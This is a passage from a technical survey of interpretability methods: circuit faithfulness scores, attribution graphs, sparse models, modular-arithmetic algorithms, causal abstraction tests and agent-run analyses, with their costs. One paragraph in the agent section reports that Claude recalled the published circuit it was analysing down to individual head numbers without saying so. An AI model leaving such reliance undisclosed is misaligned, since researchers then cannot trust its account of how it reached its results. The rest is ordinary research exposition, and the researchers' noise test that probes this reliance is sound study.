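Suppose a circuit has a logit difference of 3.10 and the full model has one of 3.56. If the corrupted prompt uses an unrelated third name, the model favors neither Mary nor John, so its logit difference on that prompt is about 0 and the circuit scores 87%. If the corrupted prompt instead reverses the answer and the model's logit difference on it is −3, the same circuit scores 93%.

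Averaging can hide errors too. If a circuit's logit difference is 2 too high on half the prompts and 2 too low on the other half, the averages match, so Wang and colleagues' measure shows no error. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues avoid this by measuring the change on each example before averaging.

### Recovering known mechanisms

The best test of a discovery method uses a network whose mechanism is known. Conmy and colleagues used two small transformers compiled from written programs and scored how well ACDC separated the true edges from the rest, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. ACDC scored 1 on both networks when it replaced edge values with zeros, but 0.68 on one and 0.20 on the other when it replaced them with values from corrupted inputs.

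On indirect object identification, by contrast, ACDC matched the published circuit better with corrupted values (0.87) than with zeros (0.54). A researcher studying an unfamiliar behaviour has no reference circuit for checking which replacement works.

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether faithfulness would identify the better circuit even if a search found it. They compared pairs of circuits with the same number of edges or heads, and counted a pair as misranked when the circuit with the better KL score agreed with the model's answers less often on 100 new prompts.

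KL scores misranked 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs of circuits found by EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and a mask method on four language-model tasks. They also misranked circuits that the researchers made without any search, by randomly swapping parts of a reference circuit. For these circuits, the rate was 4.4% to 7.8% when the replacement activations came from other prompts. When the replacements were zeros, the rate reached 53.4%, worse than choosing at random, on a task where GPT-2 small has to complete a year with a later one.

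They also studied ten small networks with mechanisms known in advance. In one network, zero ablation misranked the known mechanism and an altered version in 71.7% of comparisons. The circuit it ranked higher matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often, on average.

Geng and colleagues attribute these errors to the replaced values outside the circuit, which give the circuit's parts inputs they don't receive in the intact model. A circuit can then score well because it handles those inputs. To test this explanation, they restored some of the model's normal signals in 100 misranked pairs, and the ranking became correct in 96. They had selected these pairs, so the figure doesn't measure how often the explanation holds in general.

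Their comparison on new prompts also runs each circuit with replaced values, so it doesn't measure the circuit in its normal surroundings. Some disagreement is also expected because KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary, while agreement depends only on the chosen answer. When two names are nearly tied, a small change in the probabilities can change the answer.

A small difference in faithfulness is poor evidence that one circuit is closer to the model's mechanism than another. Researchers can at least check whether the same circuit still scores higher with different replacement values. Once those values are stored, running a finished circuit on 100 prompts with corrupted, mean and zero values takes about 300 passes, or $1.1 \times 10^{12}$ operations. Edge attribution patching needs more than that to score the edges on the same prompts.

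## Attribution graphs in large models

Circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks become hard to read in large models because each part does so much. One MLP block can contain tens of thousands of neurons that do unrelated jobs on different texts, so a diagram that includes "the MLP block in layer 40" leaves most of the computation unexplained. Wang and colleagues' circuit for the running prompt does not explain the MLP blocks. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) instead builds circuits from latents, which are much smaller units, and draws a separate circuit for each prompt.

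### Transcoders

A sparse autoencoder trained on an MLP block's output can show what the block produced but not how the block computed it. A transcoder has the same structure and sparsity penalty, but it receives the block's input and learns to predict the block's output. A few active latents can then stand in for the block's thousands of neurons.

This makes the connections between latents easy to calculate. Suppose a Dallas latent in an early layer has strength 4, a Texas latent reads the residual stream in a later layer, and the dot product of the first latent's output direction and the second's input direction is 0.5. The Dallas latent then adds $4 \times 0.5 = 2$ to the Texas latent's input. The influence of one autoencoder latent on another, however, may have to pass through an MLP block's neurons, whose response depends on everything else in the stream.

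Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which each latent reads from one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

$$\hat{y}_\ell = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell}\, z_k$$

Here $z_k$ holds the strengths of the latents that read from layer $k$, $W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell}$ holds their output directions for layer $\ell$, and $\hat{y}_\ell$ is the predicted MLP output at layer $\ell$. The cross-layer design shortens the circuits because models often amplify the same information over many layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen latents. The cross-layer transcoder reduced it to latents in the first layer.

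### Latents and training cost

The extra output weights make cross-layer transcoders large. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* (2025) describes one with 49,152 latents per layer for GPT-2 small. That comes to about 3.4 billion weights, 27 times as many as GPT-2 small itself has.

| Model | Latents | Training tokens | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 589,824 | 100 million | $2.0 \times 10^{18}$ |
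| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 2 million | 1 billion | $3.8 \times 10^{20}$ |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 5 million | 3 billion | $6.9 \times 10^{21}$ |
| Anthropic's 18-layer research model | 10 million | About 3 billion | Not stated |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | About 16 billion | Not stated |

The GPT-2 figure comes from the six-operations rule. Ameisen and colleagues estimated the Gemma figures, including about 3,844 hours on one H100 graphics processor for the larger Gemma run.

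Once the transcoder is trained, drawing a graph takes relatively little computation, mainly one backward pass for each active latent. Goodfire's transcoder has an average of 79 active latents per token, so the running example prompt would need about 1,200 backward passes, or at most 4.4 trillion operations. Training the transcoder takes as many operations as drawing about 460,000 such graphs.

Even large transcoders only approximate the model. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP block in the 18-layer model with its largest transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of prompts. The test excluded easy prompts, on which the model was at least 80% confident.

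### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied attribution graphs to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The model could get there by first working out that Dallas is in Texas, or by using a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

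The researchers run Haiku on the prompt and list the active latents at each token. They then add error nodes, which hold the difference between each MLP block's true output and the transcoder's prediction. With these corrections, the combined system reproduces Haiku's output on this prompt exactly. But an error node has no incoming connections, so the graph doesn't show where its contribution came from.

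They also freeze attention, which means that they keep the attention weights from the original run and treat them as constants. They do the same with the rescaling factors in layer normalisation. On this one prompt, every direct effect between latents is then linear. If $z_s$ is the strength of a source latent $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is its total weight on a target $t$ through the residual stream and the frozen heads, the edge between them is

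$$A_{s \to t} = z_s\,w_{s \to t}$$

and the target's input is the sum of its incoming edges. For example, a Texas latent might receive 2.0 from a Dallas latent, 0.7 from a latent for "state" and 0.3 from an error node, for a total of 3.0.

A short prompt can produce millions of edges, so a program removes the ones that matter least to the answer. It takes the size of every edge and rescales each target's incoming edges to sum to 1. In the example, Dallas then supplies 67% of the Texas latent's input. If the Texas latent supplies 40% of the input to a "say Austin" latent, and that latent supplies 50% of the input to the "Austin" logit, this path carries $0.67 \times 0.4 \times 0.5$, or 13%, of the influence on the answer. If $N$ is the table of rescaled edges, the influence along paths of every length is

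$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \dots = (I - N)^{-1} - I$$

By default, the program keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the answer. This typically leaves one node in ten and about one edge in 500, but a pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

The researchers therefore group related latents by hand. For instance, one Texas latent responds to law and government in Texas, but only its connection with Texas matters here. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic clustering, but no method produced all the groupings they needed. Hand grouping makes the graph readable, but another researcher might group the same latents differently.

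In the simplified graph for the Dallas prompt, the Dallas group activates the Texas group, which combines with a "say a capital" group to activate "say Austin". The graph also contains direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so the model appears to use a shortcut alongside this two-step path.

Lindsey and colleagues then tested the graph by changing latents in Haiku. When they suppressed the Dallas group, the Texas group weakened, the "say a capital" group hardly changed, and Haiku output other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" group, Haiku's completions were not capitals. They also found a group of California latents using a prompt about Oakland. Replacing the Texas group with this group on the Dallas prompt changed the answer to "Sacramento". The swap is good evidence that Haiku uses the state to choose the capital, although the shortcut may contribute too.

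### Human time and success rate

According to Anthropic, understanding one of these circuits takes a few hours of human effort, even for a prompt of only tens of words. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If every graph takes three hours, whether it succeeds or fails, each satisfying explanation would take about 12 hours. The published cases are successes, so they don't show what a typical graph looks like.

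Many failures come from frozen attention. The graph can show what a head moved but not why it attended there, and Ameisen and colleagues found many cases in which this made the graph essentially useless. The running prompt would probably be one of them. GPT-2 small's S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name movers attend, so a graph could show Mary's name reaching the last position without explaining why John's did not. (Kamath and colleagues' work on attention scores addresses part of this gap.)

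Error nodes can also hide the computation. When a request for malware was written with scrambled capitals and spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused. Graphs normally include only active latents, so they can leave out part of an explanation. For example, Haiku has latents for being unable to answer a question, and familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model answers, a researcher needs to know what suppressed these latents.

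### A replication on GPT-2 small

Goodfire tested the method on a task with a partly known mechanism. GPT-2 small has to complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had found MLP neurons in 2023 that raise the logits of later years and lower those of earlier ones.

Goodfire used the graph to find latents with a similar role. The one with the most influence on the answer "18" promoted years above about 12, and in ordinary text it was most active just before later dates. But it also promoted 62 when the starting year was 90, which the neurons' greater-than rule would not do. Another latent contributed only when the starting year was 11. One influential latent promoted small numbers. Another promoted even numbers after odd ones and was also active on the "and" in "pros and cons".

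The replication recovered the general behaviour but not a clean version of the published mechanism. Goodfire chose the latents from a single prompt, and averaging over many prompts might remove some of the irrelevant ones. The analysis measured each latent's direct contribution to the logits instead of intervening on it, so it can't show which of the unexpected latents matter to GPT-2 small.

In May 2025 Anthropic released *circuit-tracer*, a library that makes such tests easier on other open models. It draws graphs for models that already have transcoders and lets users change latents to check the result.

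Researchers can also build graphs from neurons, without a transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues found that both kinds of transcoder did much better than neurons with weak activations set to zero, but later results from Arora and colleagues are more favourable to neurons.

### Whether the replacement works the same way

The main objection to attribution graphs is that they describe the transcoder, which may compute the same outputs as the original model in a different way. Suppose part of a model multiplies two quantities, $x$ and $y$, that are always 0 or 1 in the training text. A transcoder could learn $\mathrm{ReLU}(x + y - 1)$, which gives the same result for all four combinations. If an unusual input makes $x$ equal 2 while $y$ is 0, the model computes 0 and the transcoder computes 1.

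The error nodes guarantee an exact match on the prompt, so the match is not evidence that the graph reflects how the original model works. The cross-layer design also risks leaving out steps that the original model takes. In the Copenhagen example, the separate transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforcing each other over several layers. If the original model does this too, the shorter cross-layer graph misses it.

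Ameisen and colleagues respond by intervening on the original model, but some of these interventions are weak tests. The weak ones hold attention fixed and set the MLP outputs in a range of layers directly, so a direct effect in the graph is almost certain to appear. The fall in the Texas group's activation after suppressing Dallas is therefore much weaker evidence than the change in the model's answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento". The researchers also usually change whole groups of latents and choose the layer range with the largest effect, and they often have to push latents to negative multiples of their normal values.

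The results don't always match a simple reading of the graph either. For "calc: 36+59=", Haiku's graph has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the latents for a final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the latents for a final 9 should give 92, but Haiku answered 91.

On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every latent in the graph and measured the effect on later latents. The graph's influence scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. They also made the same change in the original model and in the error-corrected replacement. One layer later, the two models' responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

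These checks support using a graph to find hypotheses, particularly about effects over a few layers, but not treating it as a complete account of the model. Lindsey and colleagues similarly say that failing to find a problem in a safety audit would be only very modest evidence that a model is safe.

### Training a model with sparse weights

Another way to get small circuits is to train a model with few connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this at OpenAI with small transformers trained on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, and in their sparsest models about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

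For each of 20 simple tasks, they then looked for the smallest circuit that could do it, using a learned mask and mean ablation. The nodes were single neurons or channels in the attention heads and the residual stream, and the edges were individual weights. At the same overall prediction loss, the sparse models' circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of a dense model's. Ablating only the circuit severely damaged performance on its task.

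One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 edges, closes a Python string with a matching quotation mark. The first MLP block produces two signals at the opening mark. One is positive for any quotation mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string.

Another circuit determines whether to close one list bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding tokens. Two open brackets, each with a signal of 1, give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.02 over 100, so the circuit should fail on long lists. Gao and colleagues found this failure in the full sparse model and in dense models of similar ability, which is a stronger test of the explanation than reproducing the behaviour that led to it.

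The researchers chose three circuits for their apparent simplicity, and interpreting each one took about a researcher-day. The bracket circuit has only six channels, but these have 283 edges to the rest of the network, which would make the circuit hard to find without examples of the task.

The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Training a dense model the size of GPT-2 small on 10 billion tokens takes about $7.4 \times 10^{18}$ operations, so a sparse equivalent would take between $7.4 \times 10^{20}$ and $7.4 \times 10^{21}$, which is hundreds to thousands of times as many as training Goodfire's transcoder. Gao and colleagues struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they expect that sparse models will probably never match the most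 capable dense ones.

Researchers can study a sparse model's circuit without a replacement model, but the circuit explains only the sparse model. To study existing dense models, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output a single quotation mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. A bridged sparse model is another kind of replacement model, so researchers again have to check that both models compute the answer in the same way.

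*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tests whether single weights can be explained on their own. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can, which was not true of the dense models it tested.

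## From a circuit to an algorithm

To get from a circuit to an algorithm, a researcher has to identify the variables that the circuit's parts compute and the operations the parts perform on those variables. A short algorithm describes much of what GPT-2 small's circuit does on the running prompt: find which of the first two names occurs again, then output the other one.

An algorithm lets researchers predict results that nobody has measured. For example, if some heads carry a variable for the position of the repeated name, setting that variable to "first" should make the model output the second name, whatever the names are.

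### Modular addition on a circle

The best-studied example is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The model soon memorised these pairs but needed about 10,000 passes through them to answer nearly all the others correctly. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

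The model's algorithm treats numbers as angles. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 7 + 8 becomes 210 + 240 = 450 degrees. That is one full turn plus 90 degrees, which is 3 o'clock.

The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, so it needs trigonometric identities to add two angles:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

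Here $w$ is the angle per unit, which is 30 degrees on the clock. The coordinates of 7 are (−0.87, −0.5) and those of 8 are (−0.5, −0.87). The identities give (0, 1), the point at 90 degrees.

The network then gives each possible answer $c$ a logit proportional to $\cos(w(a+b-c))$. The right answer, 3, gets 1, but 2 and 4 get 0.87, so the margin is small. A second clock, on which each hour covers 150 degrees, widens the margin. Adding the two clocks' scores gives 2 for the right answer and at most 1 for any other. The transformer uses five such clocks, each with its own frequency.

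Nanda and colleagues found evidence for this algorithm in the model's weights, its activations and the effects of ablation. They analysed the weights with a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were prominent in the embeddings, and later parts of the model used five of them. The matrix that converts neuron activations into logits had just ten important directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies.

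Along those ten directions, $\cos(w(a+b))$ and $\sin(w(a+b))$ explained 93% to 98% of the variance in the neurons' activity. This is good evidence that the model uses the identities, because its inputs contain $a$ and $b$ but not their sum.

Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits greatly increased the loss, while keeping only those five reduced it by 70%. When the researchers removed the ten directions from the neurons' activity, the loss rose from almost zero to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that comes from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

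Knowing the algorithm also helped explain grokking. The researchers tracked the five frequencies during training and found that the mechanism formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data. Accuracy on new pairs did not reveal this progress. It jumped only afterwards, as the model discarded what it had memorised.

*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same identities in a different kind of network, an image-generating model that learned modular addition from pictures.

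This analysis takes very little computation. The transformer has about 226,000 parameters, and training it takes about $6 \times 10^{14}$ operations, close to the number needed to collect top-activating examples for GPT-2 small. Running the transformer on every possible input, which no one can do with a language model, takes about 17 billion operations, less than five passes of GPT-2 small on the running prompt.

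### The pizza algorithm

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (*The Clock and the Pizza*, 2023) called Nanda's algorithm the clock and argued that some networks solve the same task differently. They compared an ordinary one-layer transformer with one whose attention weights were constant. The clock requires multiplying the two inputs' vectors, but constant attention can only add them.

The constant-attention network averages the two points instead. On the 12-hour clock, 7 and 8 add up to 3, and their midpoint lies at 225 degrees, just inside the circle. The midpoint between 1 and 2, which also add up to 3, lies at 45 degrees, on the same line through the centre. Every pair with this sum has its midpoint on that line, so the network only has to identify the line. The regions around the lines look like pizza slices.

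Doubling the midpoint's angle gives the answer, since 2 × 225 and 2 × 45 degrees both point to 3 o'clock. MLP neurons can approximate the doubling with absolute values, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$. The resulting logit is

$$\left|\cos\left(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The first factor, which the clock algorithm lacks, makes this algorithm weak when two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, for instance, 1 and 7 average to the centre, and so do 2 and 8, even though their sums are different (8 and 10).

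Zhong and colleagues confirmed this weakness in networks that added modulo 59. When they kept only one circle of embeddings, the constant-attention network's accuracy fell to zero at certain differences between $a$ and $b$, while the ordinary network's accuracy didn't depend on the difference. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the constant-attention network's logits, compared with 75% for the clock formula. Accuracy rose from 32.8% with one circle to 91.4% with three, so using several circles partly corrects the errors from each one.

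The researchers also trained networks with a mixture of constant and ordinary attention. As the share of ordinary attention increased, the networks changed sharply from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm. However, only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged numbers in circles. The researchers left the algorithms used by the rest for future work.

Later researchers dispute the division into two algorithms. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined the inputs to the MLP neurons in Zhong's own models. These inputs would lie on a circle if attention had already added the angles, but in both the "clock" and the "pizza" network they filled a disc, which is what averaging would produce. The paper concludes that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm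 for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) likewise proposes one abstract algorithm behind the apparently different circuits.

Part of the disagreement may come from where the researchers measured. Nanda and colleagues fitted formulas to the neurons' outputs, after ReLU, while Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues studied the neurons' inputs, before ReLU. Applying ReLU to a sum of waves in $a$ and $b$ produces products of those waves, so the trigonometric identities could describe what the MLP achieves even if attention only adds. The dispute is still a warning for work on larger models, because it arose over tiny networks that researchers can test on every input.

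### Causal abstraction and interchange interventions

Causal abstraction is a formal standard for claims about algorithms. An algorithm abstracts a network if the network's activations can be mapped to the algorithm's variables so that changing an activation has the same effect as changing the corresponding variable.

Researchers test this with interchange interventions, a form of activation patching in which they use the proposed algorithm to predict the result. Suppose the proposed variable is the position of the repeated name. The repeated name is the second one, John, in the running prompt, and the first one in "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Anna gave a drink to". The researcher copies the activations that supposedly hold the variable from the Anna prompt into the run on the John prompt.

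The algorithm predicts that the model will now answer "John", because the variable marks the first name, Mary, as the repeated one. Because the normal answers to the two prompts are "Mary" and "Tom", getting "John" would be good evidence that the activations encode a position and not a particular name.

Over $n$ pairs of prompts, interchange intervention accuracy is the share of predictions that come true:

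$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\text{model's answer after the swap}_i = \text{algorithm's answer after the swap}_i\right]$$

The bracket is 1 when the answers match and 0 otherwise. Each pair needs one run to collect the activations and another to insert them, so 1,000 pairs take about 7.4 trillion operations on GPT-2 small.

### Distributed alignment search

A variable may be spread across many neurons, each of which also carries other information. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues developed, uses training to find the directions that hold it. DAS learns a rotation $R$ of the activation vector, swaps the first $k$ rotated coordinates and rotates the result back:

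$$h' = R^{\top}\left[(I - P_k)\,R\,h_{\text{base}} + P_k\,R\,h_{\text{source}}\right]$$

Here $P_k$ keeps the first $k$ coordinates and sets the rest to zero. Gradient descent adjusts $R$ to make the model's answers match the algorithm's predictions as often as possible, while the model's weights stay fixed. The researcher then measures accuracy on new pairs.

At one layer and position of GPT-2 small, training takes about as many operations as the gradient search for a single patching direction. Searching all 12 layers and 15 positions with 10,000 pairs takes $2.7 \times 10^{16}$ operations, more than fitting the J-lens. A program can label the prompts by running the algorithm, but someone has to propose the algorithm first. Méloux, Portet and colleagues note in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) that there is no systematic method for choosing which candidate algorithms to test.

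Makelov and colleagues' patching illusion is a risk here too, because DAS optimises the swap to have the intended effect. Wu and colleagues defended DAS partly by arguing that its explanations can still help predict and control the model.

### Causal scrubbing

An interchange intervention alters a variable and checks whether the model's answer changes. Causal scrubbing, which researchers at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, keeps the variables the same and replaces everything that is irrelevant under the hypothesis. If the model's performance falls, the hypothesis is incomplete.

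Suppose a researcher claims that the S-inhibition heads pass on only the position of the repeated name. To test this, the researcher can replace the heads' outputs on the running prompt with their outputs on "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Tom gave a drink to", where the second name is also the repeated one. If the claim is right, the model should still prefer "Mary". The researcher applies the same rule to every component in the hypothesis, working back from the output to the input, and gives all other components activations from random prompts. In GPT-2 small, the test should show that the claim is incomplete, because path patching showed that these heads also carry some information about the name itself.

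With ten replacements per prompt, each test takes about 11 passes, so 1,000 prompts take about 41 trillion operations. The number of replacements can grow quickly in deep circuits, because a component may need a different one for each route that passes through it.

A hypothesis can score well without explaining much. For example, a hypothesis that treats the whole network as a single component that computes the answer from the full prompt would score perfectly, because there would be nothing to replace.

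### Several algorithms can pass

Méloux and colleagues tested whether only one explanation would meet such criteria. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Several combinations of simpler operations compute XOR, including "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

The network was small enough for a nearly exhaustive search. The researchers ran each possible circuit alone and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. These circuits had an average of 536 consistent interpretations each in terms of logic gates, for a total of about 45,500. The researchers also started from two proposed algorithms and found 159 ways to map them onto neurons with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

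As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network in these experiments had exactly one interpretation. The researchers also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

These tasks make it easy for wrong explanations to pass. XOR has only four input combinations, apart from a little added noise, which leaves few chances to tell two algorithms apart. The number of explanations also fell when one network had to learn up to four logic gates at once. Language models handle far more varied inputs and tasks, which might rule out many more explanations, but they also have far more components that could support alternative ones. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models has to show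 why.

Sutter and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved more generally that if the map between activations and variables can be any function, then under reasonable assumptions any network can be matched to any algorithm. They also reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on indirect object identification with randomly initialized language models that could not do the task.

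This is possible because a powerful map can perform the computation itself. As long as the activations preserve the prompt, the map can extract the names, identify the repeated one, and construct an activation that leads to the desired answer. Powerful probes have the same problem.

The usual remedy is to limit the map, for instance to the rotations that DAS uses. A rotation can't calculate which name is repeated, so a successful swap is much better evidence that the model has calculated it. But this limit is justified only if the model stores its variables along straight directions, and some features seem to have curved representations. Those may need a more complex map, and researchers have no agreed way to decide how much complexity is too much. Running the same search on a model with random weights at least shows how much the map can achieve alone.

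A limited map doesn't guarantee a unique explanation either. In the XOR networks, maps only sorted the values of a few neurons into 0 and 1, and many still passed. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for the whole network, including a causal reason for leaving out each unused part, and checking it with several kinds of test.

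They also discuss a pragmatic reply, that explanations don't need to be unique if they predict and control behaviour. This is reasonable for changing one answer in a known setting, but less reassuring for predicting what a model will do on unfamiliar inputs, where two algorithms that agree on every tested prompt may disagree. These tests can therefore rule out competing algorithms, but they can't prove that the remaining one is the one the model uses.

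### Arithmetic in language models

The clearest algorithms come from small networks trained on one task. Language models learn arithmetic alongside many other tasks, and their methods seem less tidy. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku uses one path for the last digit and another for the approximate size of the sum. These paths amount to a partial algorithm with identifiable variables, although intervening on them did not always produce the answers the algorithm predicts.

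Nikankin and colleagues (2024) described arithmetic in several language models as a "bag of heuristics". Individual neurons respond to patterns in the numbers, such as one number falling within a certain range, and raise the logits of answers that fit. Together, many such heuristics usually favour the right answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, instead found numbers arranged on a helix, which combines circles with a straight line for size. They proposed that models add these numbers with a version of the clock algorithm.

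The two accounts may partly describe the same computation, since a neuron that reads one circle of the helix would respond to numbers at regular intervals, which could look like a separate heuristic. But the accounts imply different behavior on unfamiliar numbers. A clock should work for any number the model can place on the helix, while a collection of heuristics should fail where too few rules apply.

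Zhang (2025) argues in *Comprehension Without Competence* that apparent arithmetic circuits may be coordinated pattern matching rather than real computation. In one of the paper's examples, Claude Sonnet 4 correctly explains how to compare decimals but judges 9.11 to be larger than 9.9. Such errors show that a model does not always apply the procedure it describes, but they don't establish Zhang's stronger claim that the architecture cannot carry out exact symbolic operations. That claim rests on evidence from a few model families that are now old. Pattern matching is also a mechanism, so if researchers can list the patterns and predict the errors, they have explained the behaviour, although the explanation is much longer than the one for the clock algorithm.

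Researchers have made firmer claims about narrower tasks. Wu and colleagues (2023) used a version of DAS to study how Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, decides whether a price lies between two limits. An algorithm that checks the price against each limit and stores each result in its own variable matched the model well, but one that measures the price's distance from the middle of the range did not. The test could therefore reject a plausible algorithm, but it could only assess the few that the researchers had thought of.

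### Finding the right description

Proposing the algorithm usually takes the most effort. Nanda and colleagues write that their analysis of a one-layer model took "significant amounts of manual effort". The experiments needed almost no computation, and more of it would not have given them the idea to look for angles.

Modular multiplication shows how hard it can be to infer an algorithm from a circuit. Earlier studies found that networks trained on it seemed to use every frequency at once, which suggested a less interpretable algorithm than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this result to the use of a Fourier transform suited to addition. With a transform suited to multiplication, it reports, only a few frequencies stand out, and the network multiplies numbers by adding exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 equals $3^2$ and 4 equals $3^4$, so the network can add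 the exponents to get $3^6$, which equals 1 modulo 7, as does 2 × 4.

Some researchers hope AI agents can take over this work. When Haklay and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.1 on published circuits, it made an average of 14 tool calls per component as it ran experiments and revised its hypotheses. If an agent with 100 billion active parameters used 100,000 tokens per component, it would need $3.6 \times 10^{17}$ operations to analyse 18 heads of GPT-2 small, which is more than it takes to train a sparse autoencoder.

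The agent did about as well as a simpler system in which the same model received a fixed set of results and explained them in one attempt. Choosing its own experiments may not have helped the agent. The result could also reflect the scoring, which compared only the final explanations with published ones and gave no credit for better tests. The agent did test its hypotheses on new kinds of prompts, such as ones about companies instead of people.

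Claude remembered the indirect object identification circuit down to the numbers of individual heads, but did not mention this during the analysis. To find out whether it relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed increasing amounts of noise into the experimental results. The explanations became much worse once noise made up more than 70% of the mixture, so they did depend on the results. At lower noise levels they changed little, either because Claude could still see the pattern or because it already knew the answer.

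The researchers therefore tried a test that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. For 18 heads and 40 prompts, the test takes about $4.5 \times 10^{13}$ operations. Human groupings of heads scored higher than random ones on all five tasks, and the agent's usually scored in between. But the test checks only whether the heads belong together, so an agent could group them correctly and still describe their function wrongly.

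*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents a more ambitious system that chooses hypotheses, runs experiments, checks the results and revises the hypotheses, while people set the objectives. It draws on a database of 13,000 studies of AI mechanisms and a library of 32 methods. The researchers had it reproduce 16 existing papers and found that it ran experiments more reliably than Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent. Reproducing papers is a reasonable test of running experiments, but it gives little evidence that an agent can find an algorithm nobody has described.

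In one experiment, Mechanist tested how Pythia-1B, a small open model, separates facts from other people's beliefs. When the system zeroed one head, accuracy on questions about what a person believes fell from 86% to 34%, while accuracy on questions about the facts stayed at 71%. Zeroing three other heads lowered accuracy on the factual questions from 78% to 21% and raised it to 100% on the belief questions. This is good evidence that the model relies on different heads for the two kinds of question. These ablations alone do not show what variables the heads compute or how the model uses them to choose an answer, although the paper calls the result a theory of belief.

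## The methods compared on cost and accuracy

The methods answer different questions, so computation alone is a poor basis for choosing between them. The table groups them by level and orders each group roughly by the number of operations needed on GPT-2 small. Operation counts for the circuit methods are based on 100 prompts, or pairs of prompts, of 15 tokens unless the row gives another workload.

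| Method | Level | Question | Type | Operations on GPT-2 small | Labels and human work | Main way of misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Directions | Which next tokens does a layer's state favour? | Observation | $4.6 \times 10^{9}$ per prompt | None | Early layers may use different coordinates |
| Patchscopes | Directions | What does a state contain, in words? | Observation | $8 \times 10^{9}$ per description | Prompt design | The copied state may not suit its new position |
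| Linear probe | Directions | Is a chosen property present? | Observation | $3.7 \times 10^{13}$ | About 10,000 labels | The model may not use the property |
| Feature visualisation | Neurons | Which input activates a neuron most? | Observation | $2.9 \times 10^{14}$ per neuron | Minutes per neuron | Synthetic inputs are unlike real ones |
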